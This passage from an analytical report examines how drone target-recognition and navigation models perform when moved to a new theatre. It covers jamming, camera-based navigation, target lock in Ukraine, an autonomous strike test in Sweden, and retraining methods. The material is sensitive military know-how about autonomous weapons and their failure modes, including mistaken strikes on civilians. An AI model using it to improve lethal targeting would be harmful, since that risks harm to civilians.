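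That result concerns the country receiving the advice, so it makes it more likely that the models are also biased about opponents but does not demonstrate it. Newer models have also replaced all seven. A direct test would change only the name of the enemy and keep the crisis, the forces and the user's country the same.

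## Operating without communications or satellite navigation

Jamming rarely changes the images a model receives, because a drone's camera works the same with or without a radio link. The main exception is a model that runs on the ground and gets its video over a noisy link. Jamming mostly removes outside help, which can include a person who confirms each target, satellite navigation that tells the drone where to search, and a data link that carries new images back and improved models out. A model that makes many errors in a new theatre can still be useful with that help, but without it those errors can lead to mistaken strikes.

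Some equipment designed for Iraq and Afghanistan, where enemies did little jamming, failed in Ukraine because of jamming. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study based on dozens of interviews, gives the example of Skydio's X2 drone, which used fixed radio frequencies. In 2022, Russian jamming cut the drone's link and shortened its range.

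Russian units use small jammers to protect valuable objects, each covering a radius of 200–300 metres, and high-powered ones to cover much larger areas. Ukraine's own jammers also often interfere with its drones. Hills block radio signals too, as desert ridges did at Fort Irwin. Satellite links are also vulnerable. Euromaidan Press' *Russia has found way to jam Starlink and take down Ukraine's drones* (2026) describes a Russian jammer that transmits in Starlink's 14–14.5 GHz band. Ukrainian forces destroyed the first one on 14 June.

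### What a model loses

In the earlier city example, about one in four of the targets the analyst approved was civilian. If the link failed and the drone attacked one of the detector's boxes at random, there would be an 86 per cent chance that the vehicle was civilian. Choosing the box with the highest confidence should lower that figure, but a classifier can assign very high confidence to a type of vehicle that was not in its training data. The risk is much smaller if the link fails after a person has chosen the vehicle, because the drone then only has to keep following it.

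A drone that loses satellite navigation has to search a larger area, which gives its detector more chances to be wrong. *GNSS-Denied Architecture for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Train García, de Frutos Carro and colleagues, 2026) compares several substitutes. Inertial sensors, which estimate position from the aircraft's own movements, drift by about 4 per cent of the distance flown. Visual odometry, which measures how far the ground has shifted between camera frames, drifts by about 1 per cent. Matching camera images to a satellite map kept the average error to 31 metres on a 36-kilometre flight. The table converts these errors into search areas and estimates the false detections in each, using the rate of ten per square kilometre reported for Maven in Ukraine.

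| Navigation method | Error after 36 km | Circle to search | False detections in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inertial sensors | 1,440 m | 6.5 km² | 65 |
| Visual odometry | 360 m | 0.41 km² | 4 |
| Satellite map matching | 31 m | 0.003 km² | 0.03 |

The last column is only an illustration, because Maven's rate comes from a different system. But the area grows with the square of the position error, so a detector that is harmless with a good position fix could easily pick the wrong vehicle without one.

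Losing the data link does damage more slowly. Drones with machine-learning functions still depend on people to retrain them for new environments, according to the Institute for the Study of War (2025), and CSIS reports that Ukrainian engineers frequently retrain target recognisers as Russian camouflage and decoys change. A unit that is cut off must keep using its old model. Its one-way drones also destroy their recordings when they explode, so developers receive video mainly from flights on which the link held. The training data will therefore probably cover the most heavily jammed areas worst.

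A jammed drone can't send its video to a large model on a distant server, so its detector has to run on board. Ukrainian companies therefore train small models on small datasets and run them on cheap chips. CSIS put the price of one company's guidance module, including its camera, at $50 to $100. Neither CSIS nor Scaleout, the Swedish company whose software is described below, compares a small model's accuracy with a larger one's on the same images. A smaller model usually recognises less, and it may have less capacity to learn several climates at once. Developers can retrain a small model quickly for a particular front, but that makes the unit more dependent on updates, which jamming can block.

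### Finding a position by camera

A drone without satellite navigation can find its position by comparing the ground below with stored satellite pictures whose coordinates are known. Ukraine's best medium-range strike drones carry such a system as a backup, according to the newsletter Trench Art. A Ukrainian defence adviser has warned that Russia does the same (Murdoch, 2026, *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*).

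This matching also has transfer problems. Over open water or uniform sand, many places look alike, so the image may not contain enough information to fix a position, and retraining can't add it. A network may still recognise a field under snow or a street after shelling, but only if it has learned which features survive the change.

Training makes image-based positioning much more accurate. *SatFix* (2026) tested several methods of finding a drone's position from a single image, using 45,306 drone images taken at a slant. A general-purpose vision network had a median error of 196 metres before fine-tuning and 69 metres after. The paper's own method had a median error of 46 metres, but only 52 per cent of its estimates were within 50 metres.

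A drone in flight can combine many images, which helps to rule out false matches. *LSVL* (2022) trained networks to describe a place in the same way in summer and winter. Without being given a starting position, the system located the drone to within 12.6 to 18.7 metres on maps of up to 100 square kilometres, even with a large seasonal difference between the drone's images and the map. This took between 23 and 44 updates. Map matching can therefore work despite a change of season if developers have prepared for it.

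Snow causes more trouble for methods that track movement from one frame to the next. *One year in a forest* (2026) compared summer and winter recordings from a robot in a subarctic forest. In winter, one visual method drifted by more than 30 per cent of the distance travelled, compared with about 5 per cent when most of the data came from summer. Another method always found at least 1,000 trackable points in the lower half of its summer images, and its error stayed below 1.8 per cent. The study attributes most of the drift in all three visual methods it tested to the flat, featureless surface of the snow.

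The date alone is a poor guide to how well a robot can be located using a map made on another day. *FoMo* (2026) tested this with three-dimensional maps of the same forest routes, recorded throughout the year. In late November, after a storm had left 40 centimetres of fresh snow, drift was 5.0 per cent, not notably worse than in summer. The study attributes higher drift in January and March to snowbanks, which had changed the shape of the scene. The November snowfall had apparently left most of that shape intact.

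Both studies used ground robots, which sense the snow from close up. A drone over a village would still have roofs and roads to navigate by, but one with its camera pointed straight down at a snowfield might do worse than the ground robots.

Another option is to measure the height of the ground instead of matching images. Train García and colleagues describe a system that compares altimeter readings with a stored elevation map. Its average error was 239 metres on a 187-kilometre trajectory. Snow and changes in colour affect this method much less, but it can't find a match over flat ground. The team also names deserts as difficult for image matching, so flat desert is a problem for both methods. RACER's vehicles also drive without GPS, but unlike a fixed-wing drone, they can stop when the route is uncertain.

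Train García and colleagues work for the manufacturer, the Spanish company UAV Navigation–Grupo Oesía, and obtained both position errors by running the software on recorded flights. They also flew a 10-kilogram aircraft under real jamming and spoofing, in which false signals imitate those from satellites. The aircraft detected the false position and stayed on its route by matching the ground to images from an earlier flight, made with satellite navigation over the same area. A force arriving in a new theatre would have no such images. In September 2026 UAV Navigation–Grupo Oesía (2026) announced an update that it said would limit errors to about 30 metres on routes the aircraft had never flown. That is close to the 31 metres from the recorded flight, but one flight can't show how the error varies with terrain.

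Some researchers try to match only features that rarely change. *SASGeo* (Trukhina and Vashkelis, 2026) uses roads, buildings, waterways and field boundaries instead of raw appearance. In 220 simulated trials, its methods ranked the correct place first about 95 per cent of the time, compared with 58.6 per cent for a single overall description of the scene. Unbroken forest canopy may have none of these features, and snow can hide several of them.

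Cities have plenty of features to navigate by, but tall buildings make them harder to match. *Beyond Matching to Tiles* (2026) mapped errors across four cities and found larger position and heading errors among tall buildings, because the side of a tower looks very different from its roof. War can also make the map wrong. *Large-Scale Geometric Map-Based Localization of UAVs in GNSS-Denied Urban Environments* (2026) matches building outlines to a public database, so seasonal changes in colour don't affect it, but the buildings must still be standing. *DSM-Free UAV Visual Localization via Latent-Depth Variable Projection and Structure-Adaptive Coupling* (2026) warns that elevation maps of disaster areas can be out of date for the same reason. Loading recent satellite images before take-off would fix much of this.

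### Target lock in Ukraine

Most of the documented autonomy in Ukraine covers the last few hundred metres of an attack. CSIS describes the VGI-9, a widely used guidance system for first-person-view (FPV) drones. The pilot flies towards the target area by video, with the signal strength shown on screen. If jamming begins, a cruise mode holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it has crossed the jammed zone. The pilot then finds a target and locks the drone onto it, and the drone flies the rest of the way by itself. If the link still works, the pilot can make small corrections.

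A small jammer with a 300-metre radius is much less useful against a drone that locks onto its target from outside that radius. The lock can be brief, since a drone flying at 25 metres a second covers 400 metres in 16 seconds, and the light and background change little in that time. Tracking a vehicle from frame to frame also depends less on having trained on that type of vehicle than identifying it does. Target lock should therefore transfer to new terrain better than target recognition, although no public test has compared them.

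AI guidance is also useful because drones can lose their connection without being jammed. The Hornet, an American-made strike drone, can lose its Starlink connection in a steep dive because its antenna loses the satellite, according to a former drone operator quoted in UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*. A defence source told Janes (2026) that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months and that most of the strikes relied on AI guidance. These figures show how widely the technology is used but don't measure how often it hits.

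The best-known figures come from CSIS, which says autonomous navigation raised the success rate of engagements from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. Several interviewees from the armed forces and industry agreed on them, but CSIS doesn't say how many flights they cover. It also says highly skilled pilots already succeed 30 to 50 per cent of the time, so for them the improvement would be closer to twofold.

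Other figures support the same conclusion but are weaker evidence. *Two Ukrainian companies launch mass production of autonomous drones* (Hubina, 2025) reports that the head of The Fourth Law, which makes the TFL-1 guidance module, claimed a two- to fourfold increase. RBC-Ukraine, citing Le Monde, reports that the first ten test launches with the module all hit. However, a system with a true success rate of 74 per cent would hit on all ten launches in about one in 20 such series.

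The improvement is probably real, since both sides have widely adopted this kind of guidance. But these rates mostly measure whether a drone reached a target that a person had chosen, so they provide very little evidence of whether a model could find the right target in a new theatre.

The lock also has limits. Militarnyi's *American Hornet* mentions reports of misses when the lock failed to account for small obstacles. A Ukrainian pilot told Euromaidan Press that the targeting system his unit had tested was "raw, unfinished tech" that struggled with vehicles moving over uneven ground. The interview is undated and may describe an early version of the system.

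Operators stay involved partly because choosing a target takes more than recognising its shape. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, the analyst Oleksii Hetman said that the software compares camera images with stored examples and doesn't understand the situation as an operator does. Another expert in the article said that a drone sent, for example, 200 kilometres on its own could make an error on the way and threaten civilians or friendly troops, so he expects operators to keep guiding drones to the target area first. DroneXL (2026) reports that Ukraine deliberately leaves the choice of deep-strike targets to people because those drones spend hours over civilian areas.

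Drones came closer to acting alone in Operation Spiderweb in June 2025. Ukraine said that some drones that lost their signal used AI to follow a planned route, and that their warheads activated automatically when they detected a target. These targets were much easier to identify than a truck on a public road, because they were aircraft on Russian bases, where planners knew the location in advance and almost any object shaped like a bomber would be one.

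### Choosing a target in snow

In December 2025, the Swiss government's drone task force tested attack drones and counter-drone systems at Hinterrhein, a range among high Alpine passes. The task force's managing director said camera-based automated systems that work reliably over flat or forested ground struggled to pick out targets against patchy snow and mountains, according to DroneXL (2026), which cites Janes. This is one of the few official reports of a military transfer failure outside Maven, but it includes no scores and doesn't identify which company's system struggled.

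A month later, a drone over a snow-covered Swedish range found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive. TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* describes the flight, which was part of a BAE Systems Bofors munitions programme and used Scaleout's software. People set the mission's limits and pressed a button to start it, but did not choose the target.

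Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) explains the system in an account that appears to cover the same demonstration. A small detector, YOLOv8 Nano, runs on the drone and takes about 30 milliseconds per image. The software estimates the distance Z to each object from the size of its box:

Z = f × H / h

Here f is the camera's focal length in pixels, H is the object's real height and h is its height in the image. The software takes H from the class the detector assigns, so a recognition error also becomes a position error. If the detector labelled a 3-metre-high lorry as a 4-metre-high launcher, the software would place it a third too far away.

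The software then averages the positions from successive images, giving more weight to high-confidence detections. This reduces random errors, but it would not fix the error if the detector misclassified a vehicle with high confidence in every frame. A formula ranks the targets by type, number of sightings and confidence. If the drone loses sight of the chosen target, it flies to the last known position and looks again.

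Scaleout says position estimates were within 1–2 metres of the target and the drone kept pursuing it when detections dropped out. It also says heavy fog made detection harder, but gives no recall, precision or number of attempts. The company describes the setting as Arctic, and the temperature was −18°C, but the test took place in Karlskoga, about 800 kilometres south of the Arctic Circle.

The test doesn't show how the drone would perform under jamming. Scaleout's account opens with a drone that has no network connection, but TechRadar reports that the connection stayed up throughout and that a pilot stood by but never had to intervene. Scaleout also lists GPS drift among its sources of error, which suggests that the drone had satellite navigation. Because the software ran on board, the test does show that the drone could select a target without sending images elsewhere. But it used only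 a few objects on a closed range, so it doesn't show whether the drone would select the right target among civilian vehicles after an hour of drifting navigation.

### Sharing what disconnected units learn

Scaleout also sells software for units that lose contact with their headquarters. Its chief executive, Andreas Hellander, describes the approach in TechRadar's *‘Resilience comes from designing for disconnection, not assuming more connectivity’*. A disconnected drone keeps using the last model that an operator approved and stores its detections until a link returns. It doesn't retrain itself in flight, which Hellander says would make its behaviour hard to assure. Depending on its instructions, it may continue a limited task, return, hold its position or land.

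After the flight, software on a ground computer picks out the images most likely to improve the model, such as those with uncertain detections or unfamiliar objects. A person labels them, and the unit fine-tunes its own copy of the model and tests it on a benchmark. The new version can also run beside the old one without controlling anything until an operator approves it.

When a link becomes available, units can combine what they have learned through federated learning, in which they exchange changes to their models and keep the original images. In its standard form, the shared model is a weighted average:

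w = Σ (n_k / N) × w_k

where w_k is the set of internal numbers in unit k's model, n_k is the number of images the unit trained on and N is the total. This needs far less bandwidth than sending video, and classified footage can stay where it is.

Scaleout, a vendor, says that one battalion's encounter with new camouflage would improve detection for every other unit after the next round of training, but it gives no measurements to support this. The improvement could fail to reach some units. If a unit on open steppe contributes 1,800 images and a unit in forest contributes 200, the formula gives the steppe model nine times the weight, and the forest unit could receive a shared model that is worse for its own terrain than the one it sent. A unit out of contact for a month may also send changes based on an old version. Testing the shared model separately on each unit's images would catch the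 first problem, but each unit would need enough labelled images for the test and somebody qualified to decide whether to accept the result.

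## Adapting a model to a new theatre

Methods of preparing a model for a new theatre differ mainly in the data they need from that theatre. Some need none, some need unlabelled video, and the method with the best measured results needs labelled images from the right kind of sensor. In tests so far, a modest number of real images from the new theatre has usually helped more than anything developers could do without them.

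### Variety and simulation

The simplest precaution is to train on many kinds of place, so that the next theatre is more likely to resemble something in the training data. Developers who lack such footage can alter the images they have, which is called augmentation. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main techniques for the Dutch and Swedish defence research institutes, TNO and FOI. Developers change the brightness of an image, blur it or rotate it. They also join pieces of several images, so that a vehicle appears on more than one kind of ground. Another technique uses the Fourier transform, which breaks an image into waves. The position of each wave (its phase) carries most of the outlines, while its strength (its amplitude) carries more of the style. A developer can therefore combine the phases of a desert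 image with amplitudes from another image, and reuse the boxes that mark the objects in the desert image.

Augmentation can help even when it looks unrealistic. In TNO's camouflage test, covering parts of the vehicles with plain black bars recovered some of the lost accuracy. But augmentation changes the style of a scene more easily than its contents. Tinting sand green, for example, doesn't add branches in front of a tank. Developers also have to guess which variations will matter, and Hofmeijer and colleagues conclude that wider variety doesn't guarantee coverage of the conditions a detector will encounter.

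Simulation can also change the contents of an image. Developers place a 3D model of a vehicle in a virtual scene, vary the angle, distance and surroundings, and get an exact bounding box for every image. Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues (2026), in *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain*, measured what this adds for 15 types of military vehicle. They trained a detector on real photographs, on 150 simulated images per type, and on pictures from an image generator tuned on the same real photographs. They tested it on 449 other real photographs. The scores are mean average precision (mAP), with a required overlap of 0.5 between the predicted and true boxes.

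| Training images | 8 real photographs per type | 24 real photographs per type |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 0.629 | 0.831 |
| Real and generated | 0.709 | 0.859 |
| Real and simulated | 0.778 | 0.879 |
| Real, simulated and generated | 0.791 | 0.884 |
| The same, with generated vehicles following 3D outlines | 0.827 | 0.893 |

Training on the 2,250 simulated images alone gave a score of 0.266, far below the score for the 120 real photographs in the first row. But adding the simulated images and the outline-guided pictures to eight real photographs per type worked about as well as using 24 real photographs per type. Hofmeijer and colleagues suggest that a few real images may correct shortcuts the model learns from flaws in the artificial ones. They also note that several studies found variety in simulated images more useful than realism.

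All the real photographs came from the web and most were close-ups, so this test measures the effect of having few images, not of changing theatre. Generated images can also do harm. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) advises armed forces to add them only with great caution and under expert supervision, citing studies in which models trained on them did worse than models trained on real images.

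### Foundation models and 35 landmine detectors

A foundation model starts with an advantage because it has trained on a huge and varied collection of images before anyone fine-tunes it on tanks. DINOv2, a widely used foundation model, learned from unlabelled pictures to describe what an image contains. Fokkinga and colleagues' detector, RF-DETR, is built on DINOv2.

The widest comparison of how different designs transfer comes from landmine clearance. In *SULAND_v2*, Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues (2026) trained 35 detectors from nine families to find two small mines lying on the surface, the PFM-1 "butterfly" and the PMA-2 "starfish". The images show harmless stand-ins filmed by a ground robot. The researchers trained the detectors only on images from grass and gravel in Italy, then tested them on 3,743 other Italian images and 4,436 from the United States, where the vegetation, slopes,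 camera angles, distances and mine colours differed.

| Detector family | Versions | mAP@50 in Italy | mAP@50 in the United States | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8 | 5 | 0.847–0.888 | 0.307–0.486 | 185–622 |
| YOLO11 | 5 | 0.863–0.906 | 0.391–0.529 | 184–568 |
| YOLOv12 | 5 | 0.878–0.908 | 0.386–0.519 | 117–512 |
| YOLO26 | 5 | 0.856–0.902 | 0.235–0.477 | 190–639 |
| YOLO-Worldv2 | 4 | 0.884–0.895 | 0.417–0.513 | 170–458 |
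| RT-DETR | 2 | 0.788–0.809 | 0.187–0.222 | 110–151 |
| D-FINE | 5 | 0.755–0.788 | 0.295–0.569 | 109–445 |
| Faster R-CNN | 2 | 0.851–0.865 | 0.723–0.746 | 52–53 |
| RF-DETR | 2 | 0.848–0.880 | 0.600–0.799 | 22–26 |

Every detector lost accuracy, but the losses varied widely. YOLOv12-S had the highest score in Italy, 0.908, and fell to 0.470 in the United States. RF-DETR-L, the larger RF-DETR, ranked 18th in Italy with 0.880 and first in the United States with 0.799. The next four places in the United States went to detectors that had ranked 23rd, 26th, 27th and 33rd in Italy.

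A buyer who chose by the Italian score would therefore have chosen badly. The best and worst detectors were only 0.15 apart in Italy but 0.61 apart in the United States, so the buyer would have compared small differences and missed much larger ones. A good in-distribution score shows that a detector has learned the task, but it is a poor way to choose between detectors that have all learned it if the chosen one will be used elsewhere.

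The foundation model, DINOv2, probably contributed to RF-DETR-L's result, since RT-DETR, a related design without it, transferred worst of all. But Faster R-CNN, an older design with ordinary pretraining, beat the smaller RF-DETR in the United States. Lekhak and colleagues did not run the experiments needed to separate the effects of pretraining and design. They also tested only one move between countries, and the ranking might differ for another pair of places.

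Even RF-DETR-L missed about a third of the mines in the United States, up from a fifth in Italy. It is also slow, at 22 images a second on a data-centre processor, compared with 401 for YOLOv12-S. The score for YOLOv8 Nano, the small detector on Scaleout's drone in Sweden, fell from 0.847 to 0.307. Lekhak and colleagues suggest using a fast detector to propose possible mines and a more robust one to check them, but the second detector can't recover mines that the first one misses.

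An earlier version of the dataset exaggerated the loss because its American labels had the two mine types swapped, so the scoring software marked correct answers as wrong. Correcting the swap alone raised the average American score of five YOLOv8 detectors from 0.10 to 0.35. When a model's scores collapse in a new theatre, it is worth checking the labels before attributing the collapse to terrain.

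Foundation models help less when the images differ from those in their pretraining. An RF-DETR detector trained on thermal drone images scored 0.633 on images from the same collections but 0.508 and 0.256 on two new collections, according to *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*. These scores use a stricter overlap test than the landmine scores, so only the drops are comparable. SARATR-X, a foundation model pretrained on radar images, still relied heavily on the background.

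### Adjusting to unlabelled images during use

A detector starts collecting images of the new theatre on its first flight, long before anyone can label them. Test-time adaptation uses these images to adjust the model while it is in use. *Robust Online Aero-Engine Blade Defect Detection via Dual-Alignment Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) describes two main ways to do this for detectors.

In feature alignment, the software corrects the model's internal signals for a change in their average or spread. Many networks already rescale each signal a as

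z = (a − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation in the training data. Suppose a signal averages 0.4 in desert images, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and reaches 0.6 at the edge of a tank. The rescaled value is 2. If snow raises every value by 0.3, the same edge gives 5, which the rest of the network has never had to interpret. Recalculating μ from the snowy images brings it back to 2.

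Correcting for a shift in the average works if snow changed the style of the pictures and little else. If the average shifted because the drone is now circling a vehicle park, the correction removes real information about the vehicles. The average can also be misleading if it comes from a few similar frames.

In the second approach, the model produces its own labels. A "teacher" copy of the detector draws boxes on the new images, the software keeps the confident ones, and a "student" copy trains on them. The teacher then moves slowly towards the student:

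θ_T ← mθ_T + (1 − m)θ_S

Here θ_T and θ_S are the parameters of the teacher and the student, and m is close to 1 so that one bad batch can't change the teacher much.

The teacher's mistakes limit what the student can learn. If recall has fallen to 30 per cent, the teacher labels 30 of every 100 tanks. Unless the software leaves doubtful areas out of the training, the student learns to treat the other 70 as background. *Cross-Resolution SAR Target Detection Using Structural Hierarchy Adaptation and Reliable Adjacency Alignment* (2025) warns that, in radar, using knowledge from the old images to choose labels can cause errors to accumulate. A self-adjusting driving model is safer in this respect because jolts and wheel slip provide labels that do not come from the model.

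Hofmeijer and colleagues describe another option, which leaves the detector unchanged and uses an image generator to redraw each picture from the new theatre in the style of the old one. The detector's accuracy on images from the old theatre therefore doesn't drop, but the generator might erase a half-hidden tank, and it needs computing power that a small drone may not have.

The evidence on adapting models to a new theatre is thin. The survey *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) calls test-time adaptation "barely explored in detection". *Adapt in the Wild* (2025), which covers general images, reports that earlier methods may degrade severely under realistic conditions. In the ShadowTransfer tests on American cities, adaptation methods almost never matched training on local images, though some may still have beaten no adaptation.

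### Using labelled images from the new theatre

In fine-tuning, developers train the existing model further on labelled local images, usually in small steps, and keep the version that does best on local images held back from training. The TNO researchers who ran the thermal experiment measured how much lost performance this can recover, and how much it can recover when the labelled images come from a different camera than the one the model will use.

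The researchers started with a vehicle detector trained on three public collections of thermal drone images. They then used two new collections, Kust4K and VTUAV. Kust4K had views similar to those in the training data, while VTUAV came from drones flying much lower, at 5 to 20 metres. Both also included ordinary colour images of the same scenes, which are easier to obtain than thermal ones. The researchers added these in colour, in grey, or after an image generator had made them look thermal. All the vehicles were civilian.

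| Labelled images added to the training data | mAP on Kust4K | mAP on VTUAV |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.508 | 0.256 |
| Colour | 0.571 | 0.301 |
| Grey | 0.593 | 0.337 |
| Converted to thermal, three versions of each | 0.601 | 0.384 |
| Grey, plus one converted version | 0.624 | 0.402 |
| Converted by a generator that moved vehicles | 0.463 | 0.211 |
| Real thermal | 0.675 | 0.523 |

Turning the colour pictures grey took almost no effort and recovered half of the available gain on Kust4K. The detector apparently needed examples of the new scenes, viewpoints and vehicle sizes more than examples of thermal appearance. Using grey and converted images together recovered about 70 per cent of the gain on Kust4K and 55 per cent on VTUAV. A force expecting to fight somewhere could collect and label colour footage there in peacetime, then train on grey and converted copies of it until thermal footage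 arrived.

The detector performed worse when trained with one generator's images than with no new data. The generator sometimes shifted vehicles as it redrew them, so the original bounding boxes no longer lined up with them. Colour images also don't show which engines are warm, so the generator can only infer this from the scenes it was trained on.

Training on just 1,028 real thermal images doubled the detector's score on VTUAV. That is encouraging for a force that can fly over the new theatre and label what it records, although the score was still well below what the detector achieved on its original collections.

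### Losing skill in the old theatre

Like driving models, detectors can suffer catastrophic forgetting when trained on new images. Nguyen, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Thermal Anti-UAV Detection*, measured this in a detector that finds drones in thermal images. They trained it on three collections of images in turn and kept testing it on the first.

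After fine-tuning on the second collection, the detector's score on the first fell only slightly, from 0.673 to 0.640. The third collection consisted almost entirely of tiny drones, most of them covering fewer than 256 pixels. After fine-tuning on it, the detector scored 0.068 on the first collection, and its best score on the tiny drones was only 0.083.

The change here was in target size, with no controlled change of terrain, but a new theatre could also alter target size. If air defences force drones to fly higher, vehicles appear smaller in the image. A model fine-tuned only on the new video could then lose the ability to recognise vehicles at close range.

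Forgetting can also be hard to detect from a model's weights. By one common measure, the detector's weights changed less during the disastrous third stage of training than during the second. The detector probably lost the ability to find large drones because the third collection contained none. Developers have to test the new model on old images, because a small change in weights doesn't prove that the model kept its old skills.

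The most direct remedy is replay, which mixes old images into the new training data. Nguyen and colleagues kept 300 frames from the first collection, spread evenly across four target sizes, and mixed in one for every four new images. The detector then scored about 0.36 on the first collection when they chose typical frames, and about 0.45 when they chose at random within each size. Each result comes from a single run, so the advantage of random choice may be luck. Spreading the frames across sizes seems to matter more than using a clever method to pick them.

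Distillation is a remedy that doesn't require old images. While the new model trains, the developers penalise it for giving different outputs from a frozen copy of the old one:

L = L_new + λ × L_difference

L_new is the error on the new labels, and λ sets how strongly the developers protect the old behaviour. Nguyen and colleagues used distillation during the second stage, when the detector kept 95 per cent of its score. They did not run that stage without distillation, so the small drop in score may be due more to the similarity of the two collections than to distillation.

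Adapting a model does not always make it forget what it learned before. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting* (2025) found very little forgetting after fine-tuning a YOLOv8 detector to recognise fruit. In the TNO experiment, the researchers trained on all the old thermal images together with the new ones, and the score on the old collections rose from 0.633 to 0.638. Training on old and new images together is the safest course for a force that has kept its old images and has time to train on everything.

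### One general model or several local ones

The TNO result supports using a single general model, which learned two new image collections without getting worse at the old ones. That model was given extra images, whereas Shaya's radar networks lost accuracy when less relevant images replaced half of a fixed training set. Varied images are therefore most useful when they are added to the relevant data instead of replacing it, and a small model on a drone may not have the capacity to use them all.

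Local models can be smaller and easier to update, but someone has to choose the right one. This is easy for a unit stationed in a forest and harder for a drone that crosses fields, woods and a town in ten minutes. *TTA-DAME* (2025), an entry in a civilian driving competition, avoids the choice by running three specialised detectors on every image and combining their bounding boxes. This improved its results, but three detectors need roughly three times the computing power of one.

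A compromise is to keep one general model and store a small adapter for each theatre. Developers leave a layer's grid of numbers, W, unchanged and train two thin grids, B and A, so that the layer uses W + BA. A 1,000 by 1,000 layer has a million numbers, while an adapter of width 16 has 32,000, so a unit could receive the adapter over a poor link. Removing the adapter restores the general model exactly. Nguyen and colleagues consider such adapters promising but did not test them. An adapter also can't supply examples that are missing from the new data.

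### Images, labels, money and time

Collecting enough images is slow even for a friendly exercise. The British Army's *Strength in swarms* says that a model needs thousands of images before it can reliably tell friendly from enemy forces. A drone pilot from the Irish Guards called entering them "a mammoth task".

Labels need as much care as images. Lekhak and colleagues rechecked all 33,771 images in the landmine collection by hand, and three reviewers voted on each changed box. The original labels for the Italian images had a precision of 62 per cent and a recall of 51 per cent when measured against the corrected ones. Training five YOLOv8 detectors on the same images with corrected labels raised their average score on the Italian test from 0.604 to 0.875. The average on the American test rose only from 0.384 to 0.429, so better labels did little to make up for places missing from the training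 data.

Labelling 10,000 images for a new theatre takes one person about 83 hours at 30 seconds per image, and having two others check every image at the same pace brings the total to 250 hours. Specialists who can tell one armoured vehicle from another are expensive and usually busy. Simulation reduces the labelling, but someone must build an accurate 3D model of each enemy vehicle.

Computing is often easier than gathering new data. Nguyen and colleagues' whole experiment, including repeats, took about 100 hours on machines with four processors each. Maven's suppliers sometimes retrained detectors overnight, but only after the corps had gathered new images.

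Suppliers' promises of faster updates are hard to judge unless the suppliers say when they start timing. DVIDS's *CDF CFWE tackles DDIL, Interoperability to execute Fires* describes an industry partner demonstrating "rapid development" of target-recognition algorithms in the field during a US Army experiment. To support a claim of speed, a supplier would need to publish the time from the first local image to an approved model, along with the model's scores before and after the update.

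### Ukraine's battlefield dataset

Ukraine has far more labelled images of a current war than any company could collect. Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026) reports that Ukraine opened them to allies in March 2026 for training drone software. The images are held on a platform called Avengers Labs, which has 5 million labelled frames of tanks, artillery, air-defence systems, infantry and drones, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*. Most come from DELTA, Ukraine's combat information system, and the collection keeps growing.

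Ukraine does not give partners a copy of its full battlefield dataset. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield* describes training "without direct access to sensitive databases". CEPA's *Ukraine's world beating combat library opens for business* reports that companies get data tailored to their needs while Ukraine controls the rest.

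The ministry also says that a system trained on this data detects 70 per cent of all enemy targets in real time, by day and night, and processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month. The 70 per cent figure appears to be recall, which would be a strong result on real combat video, but the ministry doesn't explain how it counted targets that nobody found and gives no false-alarm rate. The figure also comes from the war that supplied the training data, so it is an in-distribution score.

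Britain became the first foreign partner on 24 August 2026. The UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning* lists two initial projects, one that turns buried fibre-optic cables into sensors to protect bases and one on low-power chips for drones. Neither project tests whether target recognition transfers. Three days later, a defence source told Janes that Britain was considering the data for "decision support and target identification functions". Channel 24, citing The Defense Post, has since reported that the government is providing the data to defence companies to train drone swarms.

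Some of what a model learns from this data should be useful in another war. The images come from real drones and include motion blur, the effects of poor links, smoke, and vehicles whose crews are trying to hide. Many armies use Soviet or Russian vehicles, so a detector that recognises a T-72 under a net in Ukraine may recognise one elsewhere, though it couldn't identify which army the tank belonged to.

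The gaps in a model trained on Ukrainian data are easy to predict. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s new AI platform trains weapons on five million frames* describes a dataset of Russian military targets, which would be of limited help in recognising Chinese vehicles. Ukraine has no jungle or sand desert, so the data would lack both. The civilian vehicles that a detector must learn to ignore are also Ukrainian, so unfamiliar lorries in an Asian city could cause many false alarms. If Russian crews usually hide along lines of trees, the model could learn to rely on the trees instead of the vehicles. Performance could fall even on familiar targets, since the landmine detectors lost up to three-quarters of their score while looking for the same two types of mine.

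The data is therefore better as a starting point for a model than as a substitute for local images, but the access rules complicate even that use. A British company that trained a detector through the platform and later fine-tuned it for the Arctic would want to replay Ukrainian images so that the detector didn't forget what it had learned from them. Without a copy of the images, the company would have to do that training on Ukraine's platform, keep whatever images Ukraine allowed, or rely on distillation.

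### The US Army's target recognition

The US Army's C5ISR Center, which develops sensors and communications, is working on quick adaptation. Its aided target recognition software marks possible targets in drone video and leaves the decision to a soldier. *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS* (Lafontaine, 2025) describes a trial at Fort Irwin in which drones took off, searched an area and reported targets without further human control. A squad leader called it "a game changer". The Army had not yet fielded the software.

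In October 2026, ExecutiveGov reported that the center had since worked with an operational unit to adapt the software to new missions, using soldiers' feedback. The Army says it trains the models on targets in a range of environments so that they can find hidden or camouflaged ones in poor conditions. Grace Hummel, an engineer at the center, said experiments with units show "what works for rapid AiTR adaptation" (AiTR is the Army's abbreviation for the software). Using soldiers' feedback is sensible because they can point out errors that developers would not think to look for. The Army has not published how many images an adaptation needs, how long it takes or how much accuracy it recovers.

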